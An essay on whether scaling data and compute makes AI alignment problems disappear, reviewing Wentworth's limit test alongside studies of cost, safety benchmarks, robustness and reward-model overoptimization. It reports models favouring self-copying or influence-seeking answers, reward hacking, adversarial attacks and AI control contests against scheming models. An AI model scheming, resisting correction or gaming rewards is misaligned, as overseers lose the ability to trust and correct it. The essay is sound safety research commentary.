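Pongo, a commenter on Wentworth's post, suggested comparing it with the passage "The Ideal Fades into the Background" in Abram Demski's essay *What does it mean to apply decision theory?* Demski's essay is about how limited agents could use a theory of ideal ones, whereas Wentworth uses the ideal to decide which problems deserve attention. Pongo didn't think the two were opposed, and they needn't be, since an ideal can help researchers choose a problem even if a real system shouldn't imitate it.

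### Reading the verdict as a forecast

Finding that a problem is hard in the limit doesn't show that real systems will probably fail. Wentworth had discussed this in April 2020 in the comments on his post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* He argues in the post that designers can't make a system safe by fixing problems as they arise if most of the danger comes from a huge number of rare cases. He counts a trillion kinds of failure for a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a failure. (The figure is about 1.2 billion if the order of the six doesn't matter.) One commenter objected that having many possible failures doesn't make them likely.

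Wentworth's main opponent in the comments was apparently Rohin Shah, since the commenter describes the testing and reversibility that Shah had proposed under *Alignment as Translation* as his own suggestion. Shah expected AI systems to make stupid mistakes, some of which might kill people. But he thought an existential catastrophe would require a system that was trying to cause one. He thought such a system would have to cope well with situations it had never seen, so it should also be able to learn what people want in unusual situations.

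Wentworth answered with the infinite data and compute argument, four months before he published a post dedicated to it. He argued that good predictions in new situations can't be enough to guarantee alignment, because translating human goals stays hard even with the best possible predictions.

Shah strongly agreed, and said it was one of two arguments for working on AI safety that he really believed and found motivating. But he thought it showed only that nobody could be confident, on current knowledge, that alignment would happen by default. The stakes are high enough that this uncertainty justifies the work, even without a prediction that things will probably go badly.

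Wentworth accepted that good prediction had a strong chance of being enough in practice, but he thought it would fail once data and compute passed some unknown threshold. People who keep giving the same design more data and compute risk crossing that threshold. They could stop short of it if they knew where it was, but Wentworth said nobody had even a decent model for predicting this.

Wentworth put the chance of alignment by default at 20% or more, and saw a strong chance of avoiding disaster in other ways. By August he had lowered his estimate for alignment by default to about 10%. The argument had not changed, so the lower figure must have come from his other beliefs.

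## What measurements of scale say about the premises

Wentworth's warning about an unknown threshold assumes that people will keep adding data and compute. His test also assumes that both are becoming cheap enough to ignore, and that researchers can set aside any problem that more data and compute would solve. Both of the test's assumptions can be compared with measurements.

### Are data and compute becoming plentiful?

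Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* reports that this price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

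The price falls fastest just after models first reach a given score, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. A reader also asked how much of the fall reflects investors covering the companies' losses. Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year on one set of competition maths problems to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

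Cheaper hardware explains only part of this, since Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of compute has fallen far more slowly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms and not just more compute, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This supports Wentworth's premise, because a better algorithm gets more out of the same machines. But the effects of algorithms and compute are hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little or even make results worse in small training runs and help only in large ones.

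Training data has improved as well as grown. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and published model recipes from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Some of the gain from data came from collecting more text and some from filtering it better.

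In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length use many more tokens, the small chunks of text that providers charge for. Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, which probably explains much of the difference between their results.

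The leading companies also do not seem able to ignore compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The premise holds up well for a fixed level of performance, which soon becomes cheap, but much less well for anyone who wants the best performance available.

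### Trustworthy judgements

Roodman and Bye's benchmarks all have a way to check whether an answer is right, so their figures don't cover the cost of finding out what people want when no such check exists. A reader of their article called this missing cost the "price of trust", which includes checking the work and having a person approve it before anyone relies on it. The reader expected this price to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year but had no data.

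Noam Brown describes one way to use compute to improve judgements in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk he gave on behalf of fellow researcher Stephen McAleer. One model learns to tell honest work from cheating, while another learns to produce cheating that fools it. The more compute the designers use to train the two models against each other, the more tricks the first model learns to catch.

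But the training works only if designers can independently tell whether the grader was fooled. Brown points out that the grader may become very reliable where the truth is known and stay unreliable elsewhere. Designers would then be relying on its skill to carry over to the cases where they can't check it.

Wentworth described the same shortage in *Alignment as Translation*, where observations of the world are freely available but somebody still has to convey what people want. Abundant text makes a model better at predicting what people will say, but it doesn't make their ratings more accurate. In the earlier ratings example, more labels of the same quality made the result worse.

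### Which safety problems shrink with scale?

The second premise is useful only if researchers can tell which problems scale will solve. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out in *Safetywashing* by measuring how closely safety benchmarks correlate with general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They gave 26 chat models a range of knowledge and reasoning tests and combined the results into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order, and they counted anything below 40% as low.

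Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, where language models grade answers to 80 multi-part questions. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure the two alignment tests were barely distinct from capability tests.

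Both benchmarks reward answers that people or automated graders prefer, and Wentworth expects a more capable system to get better ratings whether it is pursuing what people want or just the ratings. We therefore can't conclude from better scores that scale is solving alignment. Ren and colleagues make the related point that if the dangerous cases persist as models improve, these benchmarks aren't capturing them.

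Their study also gives some reason to distrust the test itself. They found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would track capability, and they call intuitive arguments on the subject fragile and unreliable. Wentworth's test is an intuitive argument, although it concerns what is possible in the limit, which a comparison of 26 models can't settle.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of scale more directly in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 255 language models, 85 on each of three datasets, using between 10^18 and 10^20 operations per model. They tracked risky behaviour by measuring the probability the models assigned to answers that expressed it, on questions published by Anthropic.

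With more compute, the models became more likely to choose answers that favoured self-improvement, gaining influence or copying themselves. The probability of answers that involved scheming or resisting correction hardly changed or fell. The table shows the change in each kind of answer's average probability, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Training data | Scheming | Resisting correction |
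|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Even the largest of these changes totals less than one percentage point over the whole range. The models had also learned only to predict text, without the further training that turns a predictor into an assistant. Their answers show which statements they assign high probability, whereas Wentworth is concerned with what goals a system will pursue after people train it to act.

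The same study shows why a problem that would disappear with infinite data and compute may still deserve attention. Larger models predicted every regional variety of English better, but the gap between US English and the varieties spoken in Nigeria and Sri Lanka widened. Varieties with fewer speakers online improved more slowly. A perfect predictor would have no such gap, so someone applying the test would set the problem aside, even though it grew with scale over the range that Held and colleagues measured.

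Scale does not reliably protect models from attack either. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) tested several model families on classification tasks, using inputs designed to make them fail. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool.

Howe and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples of attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to become more robust, but their training used more compute. Attackers' success rate rose smoothly as they used more compute, even against adversarially trained models. For every model tested, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did, although the trends suggest that adversarial training of larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

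The outcome of this contest depends on how quickly each side improves, much as the outcome of Garrabrant's pairing of a proposer with a checker depends on their relative strength. Assuming unlimited compute doesn't settle the contest, because both sides get it.

Reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, is closest to Wentworth's own example. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model to stand in for people and trained smaller proxy models to imitate its judgements. As a commenter on *The Sweet Lesson* explains, a system trained against a proxy keeps getting higher proxy scores, while its gold score eventually starts to fall. When the system being trained stayed the same size, larger proxies kept the two scores closer together.

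So a larger proxy helped with one part of the problem, by making fewer mistakes in copying the gold model. But the experiment treated the gold model's judgements as correct by definition. Real raters can be wrong about what is good for them, or fail to see what a system has done, and a proxy that copied their judgements perfectly would also copy these mistakes.

More recent systems learn from far more trial and error. Brown thinks this amplifies reward hacking, mainly because the systems are more capable, but he gives no measurements. He disagrees with McAleer about whether such systems present a fundamentally different problem.

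### Why a trend cannot establish a limit

None of these experiments can show what would happen with infinite resources. Held and colleagues assume that error follows a power law,

E(F) = αF^(−β)

where F is the compute used in training, α sets the initial level of error and β is the rate of improvement. The ratio between the errors on two subjects then follows a power law too. In models trained on Nemotron-CC, the error was 3.16 for the humanities and 2.45 for science and technology at 10^18 operations. At 10^20 operations, the figures were 1.61 and 1.56.

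The gap had almost closed. There is no reason to believe forecasts made by extending a power law through those two ratios. At 10^26 operations, the power law would put the error for the humanities at about half the error for science, and with unlimited compute the error for the humanities would become vanishingly small by comparison. Held and colleagues describe their fits as empirical diagnostics rather than fundamental laws.

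A failure rate that falls with scale can also level off above zero, and early measurements may not show this. Suppose a system's failure rate falls from 8% at 10^18 operations to 2% at 10^20. Two curves fit these measurements exactly. One halves the rate with every tenfold increase in compute and approaches zero, while the other levels off at 0.5%. At 10^19 operations they predict 4% and 3.85%. A test of 10,000 cases couldn't reliably distinguish them, because its typical sampling error at that level is about 0.2 percentage points. At 10^26 operations, the first curve predicts a failure rate of 0.03% and the second about 0.5%.

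Trends sometimes reverse, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the proxy score and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward fell. More measurements of the early stage would have made the upward trend look more secure without revealing the later fall.

A claim about the limit therefore needs an argument about how the system works, such as the one Solomonoff's theorem provides for prediction. But a theorem like this can show what a method will eventually do without showing that anyone can get enough data and compute to reach that point.

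### Methods that improve with compute

The 2025 essay *The Sweet Lesson* takes its name from Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that general methods that can use growing amounts of compute eventually beat methods built on human expertise. The essay proposes that safety methods should also improve with compute and be safe in the ideal limit they approach.

Debate is one candidate. Another is AI control, a set of methods for preventing a model from doing damage even if it is scheming. One team designs the safeguards and another looks for ways around them, and a longer contest should give a better estimate of how often a scheming model would succeed. A third is Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which would estimate the chance that an action leads to catastrophe. Its estimates should approach the correct ones as it uses more compute.

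Optimising a system against a fixed reward model would fail the second requirement, because the true reward eventually falls with more compute even as the reward model's score keeps improving.

Irving's division of labour between theory and experiment applies here too. In deliberative alignment, for instance, a model reasons about a written set of principles before it answers. Theorists could ask whether the best possible result of that training is a model that has absorbed the principles or one that has learned shortcuts. Experimenters would then check whether real training gets close to that result. Irving was discussing ways to supervise very capable systems, and *The Sweet Lesson* extends the idea to other safety methods.

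Wentworth uses the limit at an earlier stage, to choose a problem. In a footnote, *The Sweet Lesson* distinguishes itself from Ren and colleagues in much the same way. They want researchers to work on problems that scaling doesn't already solve, while the essay is about what the solutions should look like.

The same design can meet one standard and fail the other. With unlimited compute, simulating researchers for a very long time might solve value learning, which is enough to weaken the case for calling value learning a hard subproblem. But a simulation too crude to reproduce the researchers' thinking might be useless, so there is no obvious way to make the design a little safer by adding a little more compute. Shannon's chess program does better here because every improvement in hardware lets it look further ahead.

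Scientist AI has the opposite difficulty. Its forecasts might improve steadily and become perfect in the limit, but somebody would first have to specify which outcomes count as a catastrophe, and better forecasts won't remove that need. Specifying catastrophes is a much smaller task than specifying everything people value, and may be much easier.
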